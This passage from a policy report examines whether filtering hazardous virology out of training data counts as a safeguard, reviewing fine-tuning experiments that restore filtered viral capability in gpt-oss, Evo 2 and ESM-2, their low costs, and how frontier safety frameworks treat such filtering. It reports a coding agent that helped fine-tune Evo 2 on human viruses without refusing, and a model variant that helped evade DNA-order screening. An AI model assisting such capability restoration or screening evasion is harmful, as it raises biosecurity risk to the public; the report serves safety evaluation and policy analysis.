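The new small pairs would be most useful for predicting Model C's score. The developer could train pairs at four or five sizes on Model C's data, plot the filtered models' scores instead of the gap within each pair, and record the score the trend implies for Model C before testing it. If Model C scored much higher, that would suggest that the filter had missed something or that the model had reconstructed some of the knowledge, and the developer could no longer rely on the earlier results.

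With a modular design, the developer could also compare Model C with and without the module at full size, so it would not have to extrapolate the gap. Neither approach can replace direct tests of skills that appear only in large models. If no small model can troubleshoot an experiment, the small pairs give no trend to extrapolate, and the developer has to test Model C itself.

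## Attempts to restore a missing capability before and after release

Model C's developer needs both a low virology score and an estimate of what it would cost someone else to restore the model's virology capability. If an outsider could restore it for $80, the claim that the model lacks the capability would hold only until that outsider obtained the weights.

The effort needed to restore a missing capability is harder to measure than a test score, because the experimenter has to decide how much of the capability the model must regain. One possible target is the score of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Another is the level at which the model would become dangerous. These targets can be far apart, since the unfiltered model may be harmless too, or the filtered model may become dangerous well before it matches the unfiltered model's score.

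The experimenter also learns only about the methods they try. If they restore the capability for $80, recovery costs at most $80, since somebody may find a cheaper way. If they spend $1 million and fail, recovery could still cost less than that, because they may have used the wrong method or data.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to restore a missing capability before it released gpt-oss, a pair of text-only open-weight models, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data with filters it had already built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues then trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as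 they could in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a model like OpenAI's from scratch. At $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours on a high-end chip, about 12% of the chip time OpenAI spent training the model. Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical safety case allows a similar amount, a tenth of the original pretraining compute.

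In biology, the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, on all but one of the company's own tests, and it led by one point on that test. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally ahead of the open-weight models of the time, but usually not by much. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in published protocols. It had a clear lead only on a new test of troubleshooting with unpublished protocols, and gpt-oss already had that lead before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker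 could do with those models.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company also concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release. Neither of the two documents gives the data filter as a reason for either conclusion.

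OpenAI was therefore relying on inability found by testing, particularly on tests of debugging laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned model fell short on these, though it beat the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats. The outside reviewers recommended dropping one of the protocol tests from the company's thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

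Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect of having less biology in the training data. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, because OpenAI had halved the biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After giving o4-mini the same extra training to stop it refusing, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways, and the result applies mainly to the halved datasets. But it gave OpenAI no reason to count the record of how gpt-oss was designed as evidence of inability. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing biology text made little difference, an attacker might not gain much by adding more.

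OpenAI did not try putting the filtered documents back, and it acknowledges that doing so might have raised the scores. This would have been the most direct test of designed inability, and OpenAI was in the best position to run it because it could presumably identify exactly what its filter had removed. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the model's refusals and letting it use a web browser, neither of which requires restoring missing knowledge.

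The comparison with other open models supports a different claim, that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing risk. This can be true even of a quite capable model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level.

### Viral data left out of biological models

Some developers have relied much more on excluding training data for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences than for models that learn from text. They can choose which sequences to exclude by the organism each came from, which avoids most of the difficulty of judging whether a passage of text, such as a paragraph about vaccines, is hazardous.

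*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers of two such models on what they removed. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins out of its training data. They said this was to reduce the model's capability on those sequences, and they also removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the ESM3 developers' own results show much worse predictions about mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins.

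The other model, Evo 2, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, from the training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They did not want the open model to spread the ability to design human viruses. ScienceBlog reports that the developers tested the finished model and found that it did badly on the excluded viruses. They also tried to get it to produce viral proteins and described the output as "effectively random".

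These checks covered the model as released. Black and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on genomes from 110 viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next letter. DNA has four letters, so random guessing would score 4.

Evo 2 scored about 3.8 on these viruses before fine-tuning, close to guessing. After fine-tuning, it scored 2.16 on the viruses it had trained on, though some of that improvement may be memorization. On 12 viruses it had not seen, it scored 3.55. A control version, fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73 on the same 12, and the difference was not statistically significant.

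Black and colleagues also tested how well the model could predict which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although no version of the model had trained on that virus. They scored the predictions on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, and a specialist tool called EVEscape scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore restored some of the capability, but an attacker interested in this task would do better with EVEscape. They did not test whether the fine-tuned model could generate viral sequences. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance.

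Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how much time and money it took to restore the missing capability in the same model. They fine-tuned it on related species, and within 0.72 hours on one high-end chip, its perplexity on a species they had held back fell to its level on harmless DNA. At $4 an hour, this cost about $3. Recovery was much harder across larger evolutionary distances. When they held back a whole genus, the next level up from species, perplexity fell by about 20% in one viral family and did not fall significantly in another, even with much longer training.

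They also tested whether Evo 2 could rank mutations by their effect on human viruses. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.034 with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning for 28.9 chip-hours, about $116 at the same rate, raised the correlation to 0.164.

Wei and colleagues also got almost the same result without fine-tuning. They fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, using a few thousand mutations with known effects. The fitted model reached a correlation of 0.159 on other mutations. The researchers conclude that the signal was already inside Evo 2, despite the filter. The signal could be there even if the filter missed no viruses, because Evo 2 had learned a lot about how genes and proteins work in general, and some of this probably applies to viral proteins.

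*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, puts this correlation at around 0.2 and calls it far too low for reliable malicious use. At 0.2, the predicted rankings account for only about 4% of the variation in the measured rankings. Some of the signal came from the known mutations rather than from Evo 2. The researchers tried the same method on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 52.8% better, which implies that Llama reached a correlation of about 0.10.

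The paper compares these results with ESM-2, an unfiltered protein model with a similar score. However, ESM-2 has a different design from Evo 2 and was trained on proteins instead of DNA. It also predicts viral mutations poorly compared with other protein models, so matching it is not difficult. Only a comparison of two models that differ only in the filter could show how much of the filter's effect an attacker can reverse.

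### The ESM-2 experiment

For their October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues defined nested tiers of viral proteins and trained models with four of these tiers removed. The models used the ESM-2 design and learned by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

| Tier | What the filter removes | Share of the training sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.8% |
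| 1 | All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

The researchers used tier 4 (viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens) and tier 5 (influenza A) only to sort the test proteins. They trained an unfiltered model and all four filtered models at 8 million, 35 million, 150 million and 650 million parameters. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models, for a total of 23 models across all sizes.

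The filters worked as intended, at least in relative terms. They made the models worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins but barely changed performance on other proteins. The drop in performance on viral proteins grew with model size. For predicting the effects of mutations, the drop was statistically significant only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger filtered models were also worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch, by up to 2.8 percentage points.

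As with the text models, a bigger filtered model was still better at the removed subject than a smaller one. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the tier 1 model, so the filter blocked about two-thirds of the improvement.

In models with 650 million parameters, the tier 0 filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the tier 3 filter but increased the prediction error on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much.

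Most of the damage was in one family, Retroviridae, which includes HIV. Among families with enough test proteins to measure, it accounted for about 77.5% of the 3-billion-parameter tier 1 model's total loss in predicting amino acids. It was also the only family where the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations got worse. The family that includes influenza showed almost no loss, with an average change of 0.018 across nine sets of measurements.

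The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce its performance most there, and a filter cannot remove an ability that the model would not have had anyway. But a safety case that reported only the average drop across viral proteins, 0.124 at the largest size, would mislead readers about the filter's effect on influenza. The developer should report the result for each pathogen in its hazard definition.

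The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered models of the same size. They estimate that the hardest case, restoring amino acid prediction in a 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 chip-hours and cost $47 to $79. The other prices in the table come from applying the researchers' conversion rates to the computing they report for models trained with the tier 0 filter.

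| Parameters | Cost to recover amino acid prediction | Cost to recover mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The column for amino acid prediction covers the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover, mostly from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on the listed dangerous pathogens cost about $4 to $6, and on influenza A $2 or less. The proteins of most concern therefore cost less to restore than the headline figure. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which would probably not bother an attacker.

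An attacker could also regain part of the ability without any viral data. Fine-tuning the largest tier 0 model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. On a separate set of viral proteins unlike those in the training data, the same method closed only 33% of the gap.

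### Whether recovery gets harder as models grow

Recovery took more computation in larger models because each training step takes more computation and because they needed more training data, in this case protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues had expected the opposite, because larger models learn faster. The larger models did learn faster, but they started so much further behind their unfiltered counterparts that they still needed more data to catch up.

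All the models had the same amount of pretraining data, so the data needed for recovery also grew as a share of it. This conflicts with what Rathi and Radford found for text models, perhaps partly because the teams scaled their models differently. Rathi and Radford's largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest and took about 900 times as much compute to train, which implies about 30 times as much text. If an attacker needed ten times as much text to restore the capability in the larger model, that text would still be only a third as large a share of the pretraining data.

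An attacker has to pay the full cost of restoring a capability, whatever share of pretraining that is, but the share helps in estimating the cost for other models. For the ESM-2 models, full recovery took no more than about 0.4% of the data used in pretraining. At the same share, an attack on a model that cost $100 million to pretrain would cost about $400,000. At a tenth of that share, it would cost about $40,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a frontier model, and a developer should not assume the higher one without running its own experiments.

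The study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, so their error ranges do not include variation between training runs. They used only one architecture, which is weak on viruses, so "full recovery" means returning to a fairly low level. They also trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it.

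More importantly for a safety case, none of the tests measures harm. Nobody has established how well a protein model must predict viral mutations before it helps someone make a more dangerous virus. The experiment is good evidence that a cheap attack can reverse this filter, but not that the restored model would be dangerous. The price excludes the work of finding and preparing the data, but that omission is reasonable for protein sequences because most are public.

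### When a low recovery cost defeats the claim

Suppose a developer claimed that the 3-billion-parameter model could not match its unfiltered twin on viral proteins even after an attacker with $10,000 had fine-tuned it. The claim would fail, because the attacker could close the gap for less than $100. The attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models costs no more, at about $50. Computing is hardly an obstacle at these prices, so such a claim depends on whether the attacker can get the weights and the data and knows how to use them.

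| | The missing data is public | The missing data is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | The claim fails for any attacker with modest funds and enough skill | The claim may hold while the data stays restricted, if the model cannot infer what is missing |
| **Private weights** | Safety depends on keeping the weights secure and controlling any fine-tuning service | An attacker needs both the weights and the data |

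Keeping the weights private can be a very good precaution, but it is a control, and it fails if someone steals the weights or if the company lets customers fine-tune the model without checking their data.

Restricting the data is more promising for open models. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some virus families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model had little effect on its predictions for the families left in. They find this encouraging because it suggests that the model needs data from a particular family to become good at it. Wei and colleagues had difficulty recovering performance on a missing genus, which also supports this. But they succeeded with missing species, so a restriction would have to cover close relatives too.

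Biological data can also be far more expensive than computing. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database it was trained on cost about $12 billion to create. They favour identity checks for access to the most worrying new datasets. Such checks would do little to restrict the viral sequences that are already public, which were enough to reverse the filters on Evo 2 and ESM-2.

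Restoring a missing capability used to take considerable skill as well as money. James Black, the expert who led the first Evo 2 fine-tuning study, took several weeks. In March 2026 Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, tried to fine-tune the model for the same purpose with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. Perplexity on unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but there were too few test viruses for the drop to be statistically significant.

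The comparison is not entirely fair, because Lukosiute had access to published training code that Black lacked, and an AI engineer is not a typical novice. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from a fine-tuned Evo 2 is probably low, because other public models already do better. But the agent did most of the difficult work, and agents have improved since then. If Model B's developer claims that few people know how to restore its virology, that might not stay true for the promised twelve months. The developer would be safer assuming that the attacker has a capable coding agent, and showing that the claim still holds because the missing data is hard to get.

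## Which version of the model counts as the one before safeguards

A reviewer of Model B has to decide whether to judge the model its developer built or the one an attacker could make out of it. Safety rules often settle this by basing the judgment on what a model can do before its developer adds safeguards. That works when the safeguards come last, because the developer can leave out refusal training or switch off a program that blocks dangerous answers, and then test what remains. But Model B's main safeguard is its training data, which the developer filtered before training started, so a version without that safeguard exists only if somebody trains one.

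*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one "with no safety mitigations applied, meaning it does not refuse any user queries". The two parts of this definition are equivalent for a model whose only safeguard is refusal training, but not for Model B. With its refusals removed, Model B would try to answer every virology question, probably badly, but the filter would still limit its knowledge.

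The researchers partly recognize this difficulty. They accept that a chronologically distinct pre-mitigation model "may not always exist", because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time. In that case, they want the developer to make a "helpful-only" model for the tests. This is a reasonable request when the safeguard is trained refusal, which a little extra training can change. But to make a version of Model B without its safeguard, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining with the virology left in, or teach the finished model virology.

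They want the tests to estimate how much harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access to the model, because people can defeat safeguards with clever prompts, misuse a company's fine-tuning service or steal the weights. Someone who has stolen Model B's weights can remove its refusals and also train it on virology papers. The reason for testing therefore fits Model B after both changes better than it fits the version in the definition, which is Model B with only its refusals removed.

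### Removing safeguards from GPT-6.2 Astra

Even refusals used to be hard to remove consistently. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that the models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests, and that Anthropic had not explained how often the "low-refusal" models it tested refused.

Practice has since become much clearer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model, all built on the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. In one variant, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Another, which OpenAI called "railfree" and did not release, had neither the classifiers nor the biological safeguards in the model itself. Others had all the safeguards of the public product.

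One test measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same condition. In the variants with full safeguards, the classifiers blocked every such request, so testing only the public product would have missed the problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

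The variants differed much less in knowledge. They scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excluded refused questions, so these scores measure the model's ability, not the help an ordinary user would get.

None of these variants reverses a decision about pretraining data. If OpenAI had filtered some virology out of that data, the railfree variant would lack it too. This hardly matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored so far above the experts that nobody would argue it is safe because it knows no virology. It would matter a great deal for a filtered model that scored 10%, because a reader could easily take "railfree" to mean that the evaluators had tested it with no safeguards, when the most important one, the data filtering, was still in place.

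### Three possible baselines

Model B's reviewer could use any of three models as the baseline. The refusal-free model is Model B, trained on the developer's filtered data, but without refusals. The unfiltered twin is the same model trained with the hazardous material left in. The restored model is Model B after a serious attempt to give it the missing capability. The costs in the table are for a model that cost $100 million to pretrain.

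| Baseline | Cost | Hazard it creates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free model | Some extra fine-tuning | A model that will help with any dangerous subject it does know, such as hacking | What users could get by defeating the refusals |
| Unfiltered twin | Roughly another $100 million | A dangerous model that did not exist before | How much the filter removed |
| Restored model | Perhaps $40,000 to $400,000 in computing, plus data and expert time | A dangerous model, and staff who know how to make another | What an attacker with the weights and a stated budget could get |

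The range for the restored model is the rough extrapolation from Maiwald and colleagues' protein models.

The refusal-free model is the obvious choice for a product that people use through a website and cannot fine-tune. Evaluators should give it the same tools as the product. But its score already includes the benefit of the filtering, so evaluators cannot tell from a low score what would happen if somebody undid the filtering.

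A twin trained without the filter shows how much the developer is relying on the filter, but its score describes a model that attackers are unlikely to have, because anyone outside the company would have to steal it. Training the twin would also create the hazard that the filter was meant to prevent, so a rule requiring one could slightly increase the risk each time a company complied.

It is also unclear what the twin's training data should contain. Every developer leaves things out, for reasons such as cost, copyright and quality. Suppose Model B's developer filtered virology out of its web data, but also never bought access to a large collection of virology journals. The twin's training data might or might not include those journals, and the twin would be much more dangerous with them. A company that makes a coding assistant might never have considered training it on virology, and it would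 be strange to demand a version trained on the subject. Training small pairs of models instead doesn't solve this problem. GRAM's removable modules come closer to solving it, because both versions come from one dataset.

Using the restored model avoids the question of what the developer might have trained on, because an attacker can use any data they can get. With well-chosen papers, an attacker might even make Model B better at virology than its twin. But the score depends on how hard the evaluators try to restore the capability. Even OpenAI's attempt on gpt-oss did not use the filtered documents, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could do much less and still call the attempt serious. The reviewer therefore needs to know the evaluators' budget, data and skill, and preferably the results at several budgets.

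### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a rule treats a model as dangerous if it scores at least 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The figures here are invented, and the attacker has the same $10,000 and 100 million tokens as in the earlier claim about Model B.

| Version tested | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-free model | 31% | Below the threshold |
| Unfiltered twin, also without refusals | 64% | Above the threshold |
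| Restored model | 53% | Above the threshold |

The filter lowered the score by 33 points, and the attacker recovered 22 of them. If the rule uses the refusal-free model, the developer can release the weights with no further safeguards. If the rule uses the twin, Model B counts as dangerous unless the developer can show that the filter is a good enough safeguard. The restored model's score shows that the filter isn't good enough, at least against this attacker.

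Bowen and colleagues argue that a model with no dangerous capabilities before mitigation, and strong refusals after it, is likely safe even for open release, because it would remain safe if someone bypassed the mitigations. Model B would qualify based on its score without refusals, but it would not remain safe, because its filter is also a mitigation that someone could bypass. The researchers do warn that tests can only set a lower limit on the risk.

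Suppose the attacker had got the restored model only to 42%. The filter would have held, and the developer would have had a fair argument for open release if attackers had no more than that budget. The refusal-free model would still have scored 31% and the twin 64%, so neither score shows whether the filter survives this attack. That is why attempting the restoration is worth its cost and risk.

In the original example, the developer might still offer Model B safely through a website, because users who cannot change the weights would get something close to the refusal-free model, which is well below the threshold. But the developer would have to protect the weights as carefully as those of a dangerous model, since a thief could modify them to make the model dangerous.

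### Current rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* are the companies' own policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations, but called the *Preparedness Framework* its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

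| Text | Model to test | Whether data filtering is a mitigation | Lighter duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Includes versions with "limited or no" mitigations; evaluators get the one with "the fewest safety mitigations" | Yes: "filtering and cleaning training data" | For a "similarly safe or safer" model, no outside evaluation and no published summary |
| OpenAI | The model it plans to release, in a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" | Yes: "training-data filtering" is a possible safeguard | Usually no extra safety measures for a model derived from one below the High threshold |
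| Anthropic | Silent on the version | Silent | A separate risk analysis at public release only if the model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed |
| Google | Thresholds describe risk "absent mitigation measures"; no version named | Silent on pretraining data | A full assessment of a later version only if new capabilities could undermine the earlier conclusion |

OpenAI lists filtering as a safeguard, but this makes little practical difference because of how the company decides when safeguards are required. It first tests whether a model reaches its High threshold, and requires safeguards only if it does. For this test it removes the refusals, but the framework has no provision for removing the effect of a filter. If the filter works well, the model stays below High and OpenAI never has to assess the filter as a safeguard. If the model reaches High anyway, the filter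 has not removed enough, and OpenAI will need other safeguards.

OpenAI also criticises, in the framework's list of changes, the "flawed approach" of judging safeguards by repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model. A test of a filtered model is a capability test on a safeguarded model, so it has the same weakness, though it may be a good way to find out what users can get from the model.

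The framework handles open models better. OpenAI says its tests should approximate what the relevant adversary could extract, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model whose weights it will release. That could include a full attempt to restore missing capabilities, or only fine-tuning that ends refusals and improves the model's use of tools.

The mismatch extends beyond OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical process in which its members first assess a model's capabilities, then apply mitigations if the model crosses a threshold. It also classifies data filtering as a mitigation that limits capability. But a developer has to filter the data long before that assessment, when there is no model yet.

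### How far the EU Code goes

Because the EU Code counts filtering as a safety mitigation, a developer that filters has to describe the filtering and its limitations in a report to the EU's AI Office. It also has to make the filtering robust enough for the planned release, including against fine-tuning attacks. The more the developer relies on a mitigation to show that the risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test that mitigation. A developer that cited the filter to justify releasing Model B's weights would struggle to meet these requirements without trying to restore the capability.

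The Code also requires evaluators to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. It defines elicitation as work to "enhance" a model's capabilities to measure what people can likely attain. This definition is broad enough to include teaching Model B some virology, but the Code does not explicitly mention such teaching, and a developer could argue that elicitation means bringing out only capabilities the model already has.

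The second draft might have required more. Bowen and colleagues quote its requirement to compare the model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". Read literally, that would have meant building an unfiltered version of Model B, or at least estimating how one would behave. Under the final text, the developer instead compares the risk with mitigations in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited", which doesn't require training another model.

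A developer also doesn't have to train a twin to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest mitigations. The Code's example of such a version is a helpful-only model, "if it exists". But if a developer has already trained a twin for its own research, evaluators could argue that they should get it. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with different safety mitigations and doesn't specify whether they must share a training run.

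Google draws this line more clearly. It treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from "the same foundational training run", so a twin would be a different model, while GRAM's full and reduced versions would be the same one. This distinction is sensible, but a rule that requires tests of the least restricted version might then treat a developer more strictly for choosing a method that makes its claims easier to check. A developer that used removable modules would have to test the version with the virology module, because it exists, while one that filtered the data could test only the filtered model.

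Google describes two categories of mitigation, one for protecting weights and one for preventing misuse or misbehaviour when people use the model. Its examples include safety training after pretraining, monitoring and user verification. It also refers to mitigations during training and development, which could include filtering, but gives no test of what the model could do without them. A good filter would therefore lower Google's estimate of the risk before mitigations.

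Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests towards written arguments about overall risk. Its regular Risk Reports must cover evidence about capabilities, the mitigations in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic could describe a filter and its weaknesses there without deciding whether the filter is part of the model. But readers would depend on Anthropic to explain which version of the model produced the scores.

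According to the policy's list of changes, Anthropic used to specify 1% of compute for elicitation, but in 2024 replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries. If that meant 1% of training compute, it would have been a generous amount for restoring a filtered capability, judging by Maiwald and colleagues' protein models. A percentage is crude because it ignores attackers' resources, but a reviewer can at least check whether the developer met it.

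### When one model can borrow another's assessment

The EU Code's relief for a "similarly safe or safer" model applies separately to each kind of risk, so a developer could claim it for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The developer needs a reference model that was on the market before the Code came out, or one that has had a full assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must have no materially different route to harm, score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick tests (apart from negligible increases), and have no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk.

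To qualify for this relief, Model B would have to match a model whose risk the developer had already found acceptable. Being safer than its twin would not be enough, because the twin in the worked example is above the danger threshold and so could not serve as the reference.

Even then, models with equal scores might differ greatly. Suppose a small, unfiltered reference model scores 31% because it isn't very capable, while Model B scores 31% because of its filter. If an attacker fine-tuned both on virology, Model B might become much more dangerous than the reference model, because it reasons better and can make more use of what it learns. The quick tests would not detect this difference. The condition about known differences might catch it, since it covers architecture, capabilities and safety mitigations, but only if the developer or the AI Office considered what would happen after fine-tuning.

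The relief would mainly exempt Model B from outside scrutiny. For that risk, its developer would not have to arrange independent evaluations before release or give outsiders free access to the model afterwards. The developer would still have to run the quick tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, European Commission rules give the developer six months to find a new one or meet the full requirements.

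### Who gains from each choice

If rules treat the filter as part of the model, developers have a good reason to filter. Filtering costs money and may remove some useful biology, so a company might not filter if it would face the same duties as a competitor that trained on unfiltered data. The EU Code's preamble encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and a precise filter would be a good example. Keeping a model below a danger threshold this way is also more durable than adding refusals.

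The main danger is that the developer may then protect the weights less. OpenAI requires stronger security for models that reach High, and Google recommends a minimum level of security for models that reach its most serious biological threshold. If a filter keeps the tested score below those levels, the biological risk no longer triggers these measures, although another risk such as hacking still might. Google wants to protect weights partly because a thief could remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model", and a thief can also undo filtering, sometimes with very few resources.

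The EU Code has a separate exemption from its security duties for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Filtering out virology would probably not qualify a leading general model, because it would still be better than open models at many other things. A specialised biological model might have a better chance. The Code doesn't specify whether "capabilities" means all capabilities or only dangerous ones, or whether it includes capabilities that a thief could restore.

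If rules treat the data filter as a mitigation, the developer still has to account for the underlying risk. It has to explain what the filter does, test whether it holds up, and reassess it when the missing capability becomes easier to restore. But a strict version of this approach could require an unfiltered twin of the model and give the developer no credit for filtering. The approach would also depend on the developer's reasons for leaving data out. A company could say that it removed virology papers to improve data quality, and then claim that it had no mitigation to assess. An outsider could not easily tell safety filtering from quality filtering when a developer does both, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

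A rule based on the restored model would apply equally to data that the developer filtered for safety, rejected as low quality or never collected, so nobody would have to determine the developer's motives. Developers would still get credit for filtering, but only as much as the results justified. If a team could push Model B past the danger threshold with $10,000, the developer would have to keep the weights secure. The developer would have a much better reason to ask for lighter duties if a determined team failed with $1 million.

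## What other industries credit when a hazard is designed out

Regulators of other dangerous industries have long had to decide how much credit a company deserves for removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. The clearest source of the idea of removing hazards is the chemical industry. In 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. Cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped and formed a cloud that exploded, killing 28 people. The plant held a great deal of cyclohexane because only a small share reacted on each pass through the equipment, and the rest had to be recirculated.

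The Flixborough disaster prompted Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, to write a 1978 article called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*. He had given a lecture with the same title the year before. According to the engineering magazine CEP (2012), he thought companies should eliminate hazards where they could, instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* quotes his description of inherently safer design as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) gives the much older example of building a village on high ground instead of beside the river behind a flood wall.

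Engineers usually divide the approach into four strategies. They can minimise the amount of a dangerous substance, substitute a less dangerous one, moderate the conditions in which the plant uses it, or simplify the plant so that fewer things can go wrong.

### The tank at Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The two reacted, the tank overheated, and toxic gas spread over the city and killed thousands of people. The company had shut down the refrigeration unit meant to keep the MIC cold, the flare for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber for neutralising it could not cope with so much gas.

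MIC was an intermediate that the plant made from phosgene and methylamine, stored, and later combined with 1-naphthol to make an insecticide. Storing it was convenient but not essential. The table shows what each strategy could have meant at Bhopal, with a rough equivalent for an AI model.

| Strategy | At Bhopal | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Make MIC only as fast as the next step uses it | Remove most of the hazardous text from the training data |
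| Substitute | Combine the same three chemicals in a different order, so that no MIC forms | Train a narrow coding model instead of a general assistant |
| Moderate | Store the MIC cold, so that it reacts and evaporates slowly | Release a smaller model, which can do less with what it knows |
| Simplify | Have fewer pipes through which water could reach the tank | Release the model without a search tool |

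These options differ in how much they would have helped. DuPont later made MIC in a process that used it up immediately, with only a few kilograms present at a time. Changing the order of the reactions would have removed the MIC but left the phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. Cold storage depended on a machine, which somebody switched off.

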